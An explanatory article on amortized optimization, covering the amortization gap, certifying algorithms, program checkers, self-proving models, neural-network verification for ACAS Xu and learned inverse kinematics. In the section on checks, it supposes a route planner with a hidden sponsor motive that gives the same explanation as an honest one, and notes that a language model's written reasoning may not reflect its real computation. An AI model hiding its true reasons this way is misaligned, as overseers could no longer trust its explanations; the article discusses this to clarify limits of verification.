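# Replacing checkable step-by-step computation with fast learned approximations

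## What it means to replace a search with a learned guess

Amortization is a machine-learning technique in which a neural network learns, from many instances of a problem, to predict the answer that a program would otherwise have to compute. In general use, the word means spreading out a cost; here, the computation used for training is spread over every later use of the network. Engineers and scientists in fields from robotics to astronomy amortize calculations that they must repeat very often or finish very quickly. The prediction usually arrives much sooner than a computed answer would, but without the intermediate steps that a person or another program could have inspected. Losing those steps matters when somebody has to vouch for the result, as in the oversight of AI systems.

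A typical case is running an electricity grid, where an operator has to decide how much each power station should generate so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost, while every line and voltage stays within its limits. This is called the AC optimal power flow problem, and the physics of alternating current makes it hard to solve. According to *CANOS* (2024), which describes a neural solver for the problem, exact solutions take so long that operators settle for approximations. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained networks to predict the solution instead. They used four test grids, the largest with 793 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet). For each grid they generated 55,000 patterns of demand, at between 60% and 100% of the nominal load, and trained on 40,000 of them paired with their solutions. On the largest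 grid, their fastest network produced a complete state of the grid 60,397 times faster than the conventional solver, at a generating cost within 3% of the optimum.

The conventional solver reaches its answer by repeatedly improving a candidate. The network instead passes the demand figures once through three layers of arithmetic and outputs a voltage for every bus. This single run, called a forward pass, takes the same number of operations whether the problem is easy or hard.

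### The two objectives

Direct computation means solving each new problem on the spot, by search, iteration or a formula. In the notation of Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, it finds

y⋆(x) = argmin_y f(y; x)

where x is the context (the pattern of demand), y is a candidate answer (the settings of the grid), and f is the objective, a number that measures how bad y is for that x. For the grid, f could be the generating cost plus penalties for broken limits. The symbol argmin_y stands for the y that makes f smallest. The solver starts afresh for each x.

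An amortized model is a network ŷ(x; θ) that maps x straight to an answer. Its weights θ are the adjustable numbers inside it, and one setting of them has to serve every x. Training therefore minimizes an average over a distribution p(x) of problems, and Amos distinguishes two ways of doing so. Regression compares the network's output with solved examples:

L_reg(θ) = E[ ‖y⋆(x) − ŷ(x; θ)‖² ]

Here E is the average over problems x drawn from p(x). Objective-based training needs no solved examples and scores the output with f itself:

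L_obj(θ) = E[ f(ŷ(x; θ); x) ]

Regression needs solved examples, which may take a lot of computation to produce. It also works badly on problems with several correct answers, because a squared error pulls the network toward their mean, which may not be a correct answer. And it doesn't account for how much an error affects the objective, so two outputs can be equally far from y⋆(x) while one has a much worse value of f. Objective-based training avoids these problems, but it usually needs the gradient of f (the direction in which f changes fastest), and it can get stuck in a local optimum, an answer that is better than those near it but not the best overall. Many practical systems combine the two methods. Giraud and colleagues, for example, used a regression term plus penalties for outputs that broke the grid's limits.

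Amos recommends regression for "distilling" known solutions into a faster model. Distillation usually means training one model to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger one, but the outputs can also come from a search procedure.

How much the system consults f after training is a separate choice. A fully amortized model never evaluates the objective at run time. A semi-amortized model does, typically in a loop: it might begin from a learned starting point y₀ and then take K corrective steps,

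yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − α ∇f(yₜ₋₁; x)

where ∇f is the gradient and α sets the size of the step. Training runs through the whole loop, so the network learns a starting point from which those K steps work well. A warm start is a looser arrangement, in which the network learns only to guess and an ordinary solver takes over from there.

*Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2024) keeps the exact calculation in another way. A network receives the signal from two merging neutron stars and proposes values for the 17 quantities that describe the merger, such as the masses and the position in the sky. A program then weights each proposal by the exact likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed signal if those values were true. This reduces the weight of values that the network proposed too often. The whole analysis takes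 about one second, compared with two hours for the best conventional method, and the result is accurate if enough proposals still carry weight after this step. In the paper's experiments, the average efficiency of the reweighting ranged from 31% to 48.5%.

Consulting an exact calculation can cost much of the speed, though. Giraud and colleagues also built a network that predicts only the generators' settings and leaves the rest of the grid's state to a conventional power-flow solver. That version met all of the demand exactly, whereas the faster network left small imbalances. Its speed-up was between 40 and 140 times, compared with 6,780 to 60,397 for the network that worked alone. (It is not semi-amortized in Amos's sense, since the power-flow solver enforces the physics and takes no account of cost.)

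### The amortization gap

The amortization gap is the amount by which the network's answer is worse than the best answer direct computation could find for the same problem:

gap(x) = f(ŷ(x; θ); x) − f(y⋆(x); x)

An amortization gap is easy to confuse with an error that direct computation would also make. Suppose someone has to fit a straight line to a curve. Direct computation would find the best line, but even that line misses the curve. A line guessed at a glance misses by more, and only the extra error is an amortization gap.

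Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both errors. A variational autoencoder is a model that generates images from hidden variables, and to train it one needs, for each image, a probability distribution over the hidden values that could have produced it. The true distribution is intractable, so researchers choose a simple family, often bell curves with no correlation between the variables, and have a network called the encoder pick a member of the family. If log p(x) is the log-probability that the model gives to image x, and L[q] is the lower bound on it that a distribution q achieves, then

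log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q⋆]) + (L[q⋆] − L[q])

where q is the encoder's choice and q⋆ the best member of the family. The first bracket is the approximation gap, which comes from the restricted family. The second is the amortization gap. To find q⋆, Cremer and colleagues ran a separate optimization for each image in a sample.

With the simple bell-curve family, amortization accounted for 1.34 of the total shortfall of 2.77 nats (units of natural logarithm) on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It accounted for 4.22 of 7.28 on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and 37.47 of 52.22, or 72%, on a simplified version of the photographs in CIFAR-10. The share of the shortfall due to the network's guessing thus grew as the images became harder. These images came from the training set, so unfamiliar inputs cannot explain the gap.

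A larger encoder narrowed the gap from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST. But Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) argued in *Amortized Inference Regularization* that an encoder that is too flexible fits the training images and does worse on new ones. When they forced the encoder to treat similar images similarly, the total shortfall on unseen MNIST digits fell from 8.54 to 6.34 nats. On a third dataset, of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the same constraint slightly increased the shortfall, although the model as a whole improved.

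### Small averages and large errors

Both training losses are averages, so a low loss does not rule out a large gap on a particular input. Because the gap can never be negative, an average gap of 0.01 guarantees that at most one input in a hundred has a gap above 1, but it does not limit how large that gap can be. A problem that turns up once in a million times with a gap of 5,000 adds only 0.005 to the average, so correcting it would reduce the loss only slightly. Problems with zero probability under p(x) do not affect the loss at all. The grid networks were never trained on demand below 60% of nominal, so nothing in their training constrains their output at 50%.

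The grid results show how far the worst error can exceed the average. On the 300-bus grid, the faster network of Giraud and colleagues exceeded the generators' power limits by 0.021 per unit on average (per unit is a normalized measure of power). The worst violation among the 5,000 test cases was 3.80, about 180 times as large, and inputs outside that sample could produce larger ones. Using software that bounds a network's output over a whole range of inputs, they certified that no violation for those inputs exceeds 171.85. The true worst case is therefore between 3.80 and 171.85, but the method is too loose to narrow that range. When they added a penalty for the certified bound to the training, the bound dropped to 17.20, while the worst violation in the test cases fell only to 3.70. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), an earlier study of grid networks, also found a mean error below 1%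 together with substantial worst-case violations.

A total can also hide errors within a single answer. On the 793-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues found that the network matched 99.2% of active-power demand when they added up the whole system, but 89.5% when they counted bus by bus, because surpluses at some buses had cancelled shortfalls at others in the system-wide total.

Statisticians who amortize their analyses face the same limit. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which is about pooling two datasets, treats the network's approximation as valid only over the range that its training simulator covers. *Posterior SBC* (2025) says that one of the most pressing problems with such methods is the lack of guarantees when real data differ from simulated data. Amos points to a partial remedy for cases where testing the quality of a prediction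 takes little computation. A program can then detect the failures and pass them to a slower solver.

### When the training pays for itself

Let C be the cost of training, including the cost of producing the solved examples, and suppose that each search costs s and each network pass costs n. Solving N problems directly costs N·s. Solving them with the network costs C + N·n. The two are equal when N·s = C + N·n, which gives

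N = C / (s − n)

The network saves computation overall only if a pass through it takes less computation than a search, and only after enough uses to make up for its training. *Fast and Robust Likelihood-Guided Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Amortized Variational Inference* (2026), for example, describes a method for removing motion blur from photographs in which a network provides the starting point for an iterative restoration. Training took 6.6 hours (23,760 seconds) of processor time. Restoration took 28.7 seconds per image without the network and 20.5 seconds with it, so the 8.2 seconds saved per image make up for the training time after about 2,900 images.

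The number of runs needed before a network saves time overall depends heavily on what it replaces. In *Efficient Neural Surrogates for Linear Radiation Transport*, Gonzales, Schotthöfer and Hauck (2026) trained networks to replace a simulation of particles moving through shielding and other materials. The simulation steps forward in time rather than searching, but the break-even calculation is the same. On their first benchmark, a simulation took 13.62 seconds and a network pass took 0.069, so the network made up for the computing time spent creating it after about 917 runs. On the second, the break-even point was 781 runs against the accurate simulation, but roughly 15,322 against a coarse one that took under two seconds. The coarse simulation misjudged the absorption of radiation at the centre of the device by 10.6%, while the network was off by less than 1%, so the larger figure matters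 only to someone who can accept the coarse simulation's error.

At the other extreme, *Near-instantaneous Atmospheric Retrievals and Model Comparison with FASTER* (2025) reports a network that infers the properties of an atmosphere. Training it took about as much computation as a single conventional analysis, so it starts saving computation almost immediately. But Amos warns that learning a model often takes more computation than solving the original problems would have.

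The formula leaves out urgency. Astronomers who want to point a telescope at a neutron-star merger cannot use an analysis that arrives two hours later, however rarely such mergers occur. Gonzales and colleagues point out that the time it takes to get one good answer is what matters in such settings, and that training is done in advance.

### Direct and amortized systems in practice

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, brought the distinction from statistics into the discussion of AI safety. *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (Millidge, 2022) defines a direct optimizer as one that computes a response to each situation as it arises. The standard example is a game program that builds a tree of possible moves and replies before each move. An amortized optimizer learns a function from a collection of problems and successful solutions, then generalizes from them to new problems. A chess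 program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, whereas an amortized one would have to learn from millions of games.

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a revised version of the essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture, compares what direct and amortized optimizers would do with unlimited computing power. The direct optimizer would find the best solution. The amortized optimizer would find the best estimate of that solution that its data support, which would fall short if the data contained only mediocre solutions. This contrast fits regression better than objective-based training, where the network has no example solutions to limit it. Millidge also argues that amortized systems are probably safer, a claim that depends on their staying close to behaviour seen in training.

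Few working systems use only search or only learned guesses. In AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, a network suggests promising moves and estimates how good a position is, and a tree search uses both to choose the move. The network's guesses let the search skip most of the tree, and the search then corrects those guesses. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a similar hybrid that relies mostly on amortization, though he says he is highly uncertain.

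Language models mix the two in a less obvious way. Most are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and let each position draw on information from other positions. A transformer writes text one token at a time, using one forward pass per token, and each pass is an amortized guess at the next token. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. Each of its tokens becomes input to later passes, so the model can use intermediate results and spend more computation on harder problems. Millidge describes prompting for such text as eliciting "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability". On that view, training a model to give the same answer without the text amortizes a computation that it used to do in writing.

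## What can be checked: the answer, the steps or the whole program

A network that answers in one pass leaves no readable record of its steps, but its answer may still be easy to check. For example, a completed sudoku can be checked against the rules without knowing how it was solved. How much the missing steps matter depends on what someone wants to know about the answer.

Engineers can check each answer, the steps that led to it, or the whole program. A checker can test an answer by itself or with a certificate, which is extra output that lets an independent checker confirm the answer without trusting whatever produced it. A checker can also examine the trace, the record of intermediate steps that a computation leaves behind. Engineers can verify a whole function before anyone uses it by proving that it has some property for every input in a given range. Amortization removes the search's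 trace, but the other two checks are often still possible.

### A valid route and a shortest route

A small map has five one-way roads: S to A (2 km), S to B (5 km), A to B (2 km), A to T (7 km) and B to T (3 km). Suppose a neural network proposes S–A–B–T, which is 7 km long, as the shortest route from S to T. Checking that this route is valid only requires looking up its three roads. Checking that it is the shortest seems to require searching through all the alternatives, and a real map has too many to list.

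Distance labels make that search unnecessary. Each junction v gets a number D(v), here D(S) = 0, D(A) = 2, D(B) = 4 and D(T) = 7. The checker confirms that D(S) is zero and that every road from u to v, with length c(u, v), satisfies

D(v) ≤ D(u) + c(u, v)

So the label rises along each road by at most the road's length. Any route from S to T takes the label from 0 to 7, so it must be at least 7 km long. The proposed route is exactly 7 km, so no route is shorter. The checker makes one comparison per road, however many routes the map contains.

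Any method can supply the labels. A conventional search computes them along the way, but a network could also guess them together with the route. A bad guess either breaks an inequality and is rejected by the checker, or gives a lower bound that is true but too low to prove anything useful. When the route is not the best one, the labels can still limit how much longer it is than the best. If the network had proposed S–B–T, which is 8 km, they would show that no other route could save more than 1 km. This limits the amortization gap for this particular problem, which an average over test problems cannot do.

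The checker's rule needs its own proof. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives a version of the rule that certifies the distances to all junctions at once. This version also requires every junction except S to have an incoming road for which the two sides of the inequality are equal. It works if all lengths are positive. If some roads have length zero, wrong labels can pass every test, so the checker needs a further condition.

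### A satisfying assignment and the claim that none exists

A logical formula combines variables that are each either true or false, and an assignment of values to the variables satisfies the formula if it makes the whole formula true. Anyone can check a proposed assignment by substituting the values. Checking a claim that no satisfying assignment exists is much harder, since a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments.

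A short argument can sometimes show that a formula is unsatisfiable. An example is the formula made up of the four conditions "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". The first two force a to be true, since b alone cannot satisfy both, and the last two likewise force a to be false, so no assignment satisfies all four. This kind of argument is called a resolution proof. It repeatedly combines two conditions, one containing a variable and the other its negation, until it reaches a contradiction. The proof can serve both as the trace of a search and as a certificate for the result. Each step is easy to check, but McConnell and colleagues note that the number of steps may be exponential in the size of the formula.

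Computer scientists describe this asymmetry with two classes of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares such a certificate to a proof in a book, which the reader checks without asking the author anything. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" has such a certificate. The problem of deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP and co-NP differ, and if they do, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate of any kind. Shortest routes are an easier case, because the route proves that a distance is achievable and the labels prove that no shorter distance is.

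A network that reports "satisfiable" can attach a satisfying assignment, but one that reports "unsatisfiable" may have no short proof to attach. It cannot write out an exponentially long proof in a single pass of fixed size.

### Certifying algorithms

McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm certifying if it returns a certificate w, which they call a witness, with every output y. A checker then applies a test W(x, y, w) to the input, the output and the witness. If φ(x) is the condition that inputs have to meet, and ψ(x, y) means that y is a correct output for x, the test must satisfy

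φ(x) and W(x, y, w) ⟹ ψ(x, y)

The test must also be easy to carry out, and the implication must have a simple proof. The user does not need to understand how the program found the witness or why one always exists.

The condition φ(x) can contain an unchecked assumption. Binary search, for example, looks for a number in a sorted list. If the number is absent, the witness is the two neighbouring entries it would fall between. This pair proves the number is absent only if the list is sorted, and checking that generally requires reading the whole list.

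A simple certifying algorithm tests whether a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges) is bipartite, which means that one can colour the nodes red and green so that every edge joins a red node to a green one. In a connected graph, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Colour one node red, its neighbours green, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on, recording which node passed on each colour.
2. If every edge now joins two different colours, return "yes" with the colouring as the witness.
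3. If some edge joins two nodes of the same colour, follow the recorded links from both ends back to where they meet. Together with that edge, these paths form a loop with an odd number of edges. Return "no" with the loop as the witness.

A loop with an odd number of points proves the "no", because the two colours would have to alternate around it, and the first and last points, which are joined, would get the same colour.

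Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who co-wrote the survey, adopted certification because of a bug. A program in their software library LEDA tested whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn without crossing edges. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had reported as non-planar, together with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The algorithm was well known and correct, but their implementation contained a mistake that took them some days to find. They later changed the program to return a witness for either answer.

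Certification adds little running time for some problems, such as bipartiteness, but for planarity it multiplied the running time by two to ten. McConnell and colleagues also prove that any deterministic program can produce a certificate with at most a constant-factor slowdown, but their construction requires a formal proof that the program is correct. A trained network usually has no such proof, so someone has to find a certificate suited to the problem and get the network to produce it.

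### Program checking

A program checker needs no certificate. Instead, it runs the program on other inputs and looks for inconsistencies. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed the theory, and Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's definition. Given a program P, an input I and a confidence level k, the checker must meet two conditions:

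- If P is correct on every input, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If P is wrong on I, it outputs "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

If program P is right on input I but wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict. Because neural networks usually make some errors, a checker that catches their wrong answers might also reject right ones. Kompella and Adleman add that a useful checker, not counting its calls to P, must run much faster than any program for the problem, since otherwise it could solve the problem itself.

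One of Blum and Kannan's checkers is for graph isomorphism, the question of whether two graphs are the same except for the names of their nodes. A "yes" can be checked with a renaming that turns one graph into the other. If P reports that G and H are different, the checker tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles the names of its nodes, and runs P to compare the result with G. If P is correct, it reports a match exactly when the coin chose G. But if G and H are the same graph, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so P's answer agrees with the coin only half the time. The chance that a false "different" passes 20 such rounds is less than one in a million.

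Kompella and Adleman's checker is for modular exponentiation, the calculation behind RSA encryption. It uses the identity aᵇ · aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ. The checker first runs tests to establish, with high confidence, that P is right for most exponents. It then picks a random f and tests whether the product of P's results for b and f matches its result for b + f.

For some problems, a random test can check the answer without running P again. McConnell and colleagues describe Freivalds's 1977 method for checking a matrix product AB = C. In arithmetic with only zeros and ones, the checker picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so repeated tests make an undetected error very unlikely. For n-by-n matrices, each test takes about n² steps, while schoolbook multiplication takes about n³.

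### Models trained to prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to neural networks. A self-proving model outputs an answer y to a problem x, then responds to queries from a verifier V, which accepts or rejects y. V is an ordinary program written by hand, and its designers have to prove that it has two properties. Completeness means that some prover can get V to accept the correct answer to every problem. Soundness means that, on any problem, a prover's chance of getting V to accept a wrong answer is at most s, a small number called the soundness error. This holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how V works.

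The model itself comes with a weaker guarantee. Its verifiability is the probability that V accepts its answer when the problem comes from a distribution μ:

ver(θ) = Pr[V accepts y], with x drawn from μ and y from the model

This is an average, like the training losses in the previous section. If verifiability is at least β, the model correctly answers at least a fraction β − s of problems from μ. With β = 0.95 and s = 0.01, that is 94%. On unfamiliar problems, the model may be wrong much more often or may fail to prove correct answers. But V's soundness does not depend on μ, so a wrong answer still has at most a 1% chance of being accepted. The user sees more rejections and can pass the rejected problems to a fallback, a slower method that they trust.

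Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such models. In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate recorded exchanges that the verifier V accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model generates its own exchanges and is rewarded for those that V accepts.

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. A simple equation can certify the answer. For example, the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and 6 = 3·30 − 1·84. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must therefore divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger. With a variant of transcript learning, verifiability reached 96%, according to Papernotes' summary, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. Conventional programs solve this problem quickly, so the experiment mainly shows that a network can learn to produce proofs as well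 as answers.

Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including whether a formula is unsatisfiable. An unsatisfiable formula may have no short certificate, but a verifier can use random queries to the prover instead. However, the theory does not limit how much work the prover has to do, and a network of practical size may not be able to do it.

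The guarantee also depends on using a hand-written verifier. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a language model used as the verifier may reject sound answers or miss errors when it works near the limit of its competence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most machine-learning work of this kind uses a verifier mainly during training. That may improve a model's answers, but it does not certify any particular answer the model gives later.

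### ACAS Xu: verifying networks before use

Sometimes there is no practical way to check an answer when it arrives. If a collision-avoidance system advises an aircraft to turn left, whether that was good advice depends on what both aircraft do next. But engineers can try to verify the system in advance.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It takes five inputs (the distance, two angles and two speeds) and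 scores each of the five possible advisories. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

Previous certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so a fault could lie between the tested points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a method for checking the whole range.

Each ACAS Xu network contains 300 rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. With every ReLU fixed in one of these two states, the network would be a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, could check whether a property holds. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, and initially allows a ReLU's output to be wrong for its input. It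 then repairs these errors one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases, one for each state, only if that ReLU has needed five repairs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the states of all the others.

They tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
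| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first of two such properties) | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | – |
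| If vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy with the lookup table, and the plan was to retrain that network.

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are not strictly guaranteed, because Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. They could show that a slight change to any input has little effect on the output, but only for small networks. They also did not prove that following the advice prevents collisions. Proving that would require combining the networks with a model of how the aircraft move.

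The asymmetry between NP and co-NP also applies here. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some input violates a property is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. A violating input is a short certificate, since anyone can run the network on it, but a report that no such input exists has no equally simple certificate. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rules of an annual competition for verification tools reflect this. If two tools disagree, the organizers accept the claimed violation only if the tool supplies an input that produces it. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

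The 2025 competition ranked seven tools. Its test problems still included the ACAS Xu networks, alongside much larger image classifiers and networks for AC optimal power flow. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on the values inside a network and splits the problem into cases where the bounds are too loose. It can handle many kinds of network, including transformers, but Kaulen and colleagues still call network verification an open problem. Each set of test problems had a total time limit of at most six hours, and one tool offers only probabilistic guarantees when networks are too large for its exact methods. These tools also need properties that can be written as inequalities between inputs and outputs. Someone can write "never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large" this way, but nobody has such a formula for honesty.

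### What each check establishes

| Question | Check on the answer | Check on the trace | Check on the whole function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: does the answer meet the stated conditions? | Often easy without a certificate | Unnecessary if the answer is easy to test | Possible over a range of inputs, if the network is small enough |
| Optimality: is there nothing better? | Needs a certificate, such as distance labels | Must justify every alternative that the search ruled out | Needs a property that includes the optimum or a bound on it |
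| Absence: is there no solution at all? | Needs a certificate that may be very long, or an interactive proof | A resolution proof can settle it step by step | Must rule out every false "no solution" in the range |
| Reasons: why did the system choose this action? | No standard certificate | Gives evidence if the record shows the computation that determined the action | Can test whether a particular input affects the action |

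Reasons have no standard certificate because a certificate proves something about an input and an output, while a reason is a fact about the process that led from one to the other. Suppose two route planners both return S–A–B–T, one because it minimizes distance and the other because it sends drivers past a sponsor's petrol station at B. Both can supply the same distance labels, and a checker would be right to accept them because the route is the shortest. Requiring each planner to output its reason would not help, since the second could give the same explanation as the first.

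If the planners use direct computation, an inspector can read the code to see what each search minimizes, and rerun it to confirm that the trace is genuine. An inspector can rerun a network too, but the record of a forward pass is a long list of numbers, with no labels showing which represent distance and which represent the petrol station. Verifying the whole function could show whether moving the petrol station ever changes the route, but only if someone already suspects it might. A language model's written reasoning is easier to read than those numbers, but it may not describe the computation that produced the action.

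## Inverse kinematics: a guess that is cheap to test

A robot arm moves by turning its joints, but a task usually specifies where the hand should go. Forward kinematics calculates the hand's pose (its position and orientation) from the joint angles. Inverse kinematics does the reverse, finding joint angles that produce a given pose. The forward calculation is a short formula with exactly one result, whereas the inverse problem can have no solution, several or infinitely many. Inverse kinematics is convenient to amortize because the forward formula can generate any number of solved examples for training a network, and can then test every answer the network gives.

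### A two-link arm

Consider an arm that moves in a flat plane and has two links, each 1 m long. The first joint sets the angle θ₁ between the first link and the horizontal, and the elbow bends by an angle θ₂. Forward kinematics gives the position of the hand:

x = cos θ₁ + cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = sin θ₁ + sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

Squaring both equations and adding them gives x² + y² = 2 + 2 cos θ₂, so

cos θ₂ = (x² + y² − 2) / 2

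Because the links are equally long, the first angle is θ₁ = φ − θ₂/2, where φ is the direction from the base to the target. For the target (1, 1), φ is 45° and the cosine of the elbow angle θ₂ is 0, so θ₂ can be 90° or −90°. The two solutions (θ₁, θ₂) are (0°, 90°) and (90°, −90°).

Suppose a network outputs the joint angles (3°, 88°). Forward kinematics puts the hand at (0.981, 1.052), about 5.5 cm from the target, so we know the error before the arm moves. This distance is also the amortization gap. Measuring the gap normally requires finding the best answer first, but here we already know that the best answer for any reachable target has zero error.

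For the target (2.5, 0), the formula requires an elbow angle with a cosine of 2.125. No angle has a cosine above 1, which proves that the arm cannot reach the target. A network would still return angles, perhaps (5°, −8°), which would leave the hand 51 cm from the target. The failed test shows that this guess is wrong, but it doesn't show that the target is out of reach.

### Analytic solvers

The formula above is a simple analytic solver. Many industrial arms have six joints, with the axes of the last three meeting at one point in the wrist. Turning those three joints changes the hand's orientation without moving that point. An analytic solver for these arms therefore works out where the wrist point must be, finds the first three angles from its position, and finds the last three from the hand's orientation.

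Such solvers are exact and return every solution. They can also detect unreachable poses: *IKBT* (2017) describes a program that derives the formulas for a given arm and writes code that raises a flag if, for example, it has to find an angle whose sine is 1.2. (This test does not consider limits on how far each joint can turn.)

General formulas of this kind do not exist for arms with seven or more joints. A seventh joint usually lets the elbow swing while the hand stays still, so a single hand pose can have infinitely many solutions.

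### Iterative solvers

An iterative solver starts from some joint angles and improves them step by step. It uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how the hand moves when each joint turns slightly. The basic method has three steps:

1. Use forward kinematics to find the error r between the target and the current pose.
2. Solve J Δθ = r for the change in joint angles Δθ that would remove the error if the arm's motion were linear.
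3. Apply the change and repeat until the error is small enough.

For the two-link arm and the target (1, 1), starting from (30°, 60°), the method leaves this trace:

| Step | θ₁ | θ₂ | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0° | 60.0° | 52 cm |
| 1 | −3.1° | 101.9° | 17 cm |
| 2 | −0.7° | 90.7° | 1.2 cm |
| 3 | 0.0° | 90.0° | 0.07 mm |

Starting from (60°, −60°) leads to the other solution. Each run finds at most one solution, and the starting point determines which.

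The method fails if it starts from (45°, 0°), where the arm is straight and the target lies along its line, because a small turn of either joint only moves the hand sideways. This is a singularity, a configuration in which the hand cannot move in some direction and the Jacobian has no inverse. Close to a singularity, small hand movements can require large joint movements. Pulling the hand 1 mm inwards from full stretch bends the elbow by 3.6°, compared with 0.08° when the elbow is at a right angle.

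Many solvers therefore use a damped step called Levenberg–Marquardt, which Yasutake, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *HJCD-IK*, write as

(JᵀJ + λD) Δθ = Jᵀr

where D is a diagonal scaling matrix and a larger λ gives smaller, safer steps. Damping does not help at exactly (45°, 0°), where the step is zero, so the solver needs a new starting point.

TRAC-IK, a widely used solver, combines two iterative methods. One uses the Jacobian and restarts from random angles when it gets stuck. The other minimizes the squared error while respecting the joint limits. The first is faster but succeeds less often. If neither finds a solution, the pose may be unreachable, or the search may have missed a solution that exists.

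### Training through forward kinematics

The simplest learned solver uses regression on joint angles, so it tends to average the solutions to a pose. If both solutions for (1, 1) are equally common in the training data, the average is (45°, 0°), a straight arm with its hand 59 cm from the target. *Neural Inverse Kinematics* (Bensadoun, Gur and colleagues, 2022) reports similarly large errors on real designs for an ordinary network that output all the joint angles at once. It missed by an average of 59.1 cm on a six-joint arm and 57.7 cm on a seven-joint one, although both arms reach only about 85 cm.

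Distal teacher learning avoids the averaging by measuring the error at the hand. The network outputs joint angles, a fixed forward formula converts them into a pose, and training adjusts the network to reduce the distance between that pose and the target. This is objective-based training in Amos's sense. Both solutions for (1, 1) have zero loss.

*Comparison of Distal Teacher Learning with Numerical and Analytical Methods* (von Oehsen, Fabisch and colleagues, 2020) tested this approach on three robot arms. The table gives the share of poses that each method solved within a loose tolerance of 1 cm and 0.03 radians (1.7°) and a strict one of 1 mm and 0.01 radians (0.6°).

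| Arm | Analytic | TRAC-IK | Network, loose tolerance | Network, strict tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 joints, in a plane | 100% | 100% | 98.08% | 89.34% |
| 6 joints | 100% | 98.44% | 94.53% | 9.59% |
| 15 joints | Not available | 93.23% | 97.73% | 59.65% |

Training the networks for the strict test took four million examples and, for the 15-joint arm, about two weeks. The comparison also favours the networks because their answers were allowed to break the joint limits. In a separate test with fewer training examples, 71% of the network's answers for the six-joint arm broke at least one limit, as did every answer for the 15-joint arm. Penalising violations in the training loss reduced these shares to between 1% and 2%, but raised the average position error on the six-joint arm from 0.8 cm to 4.0 cm.

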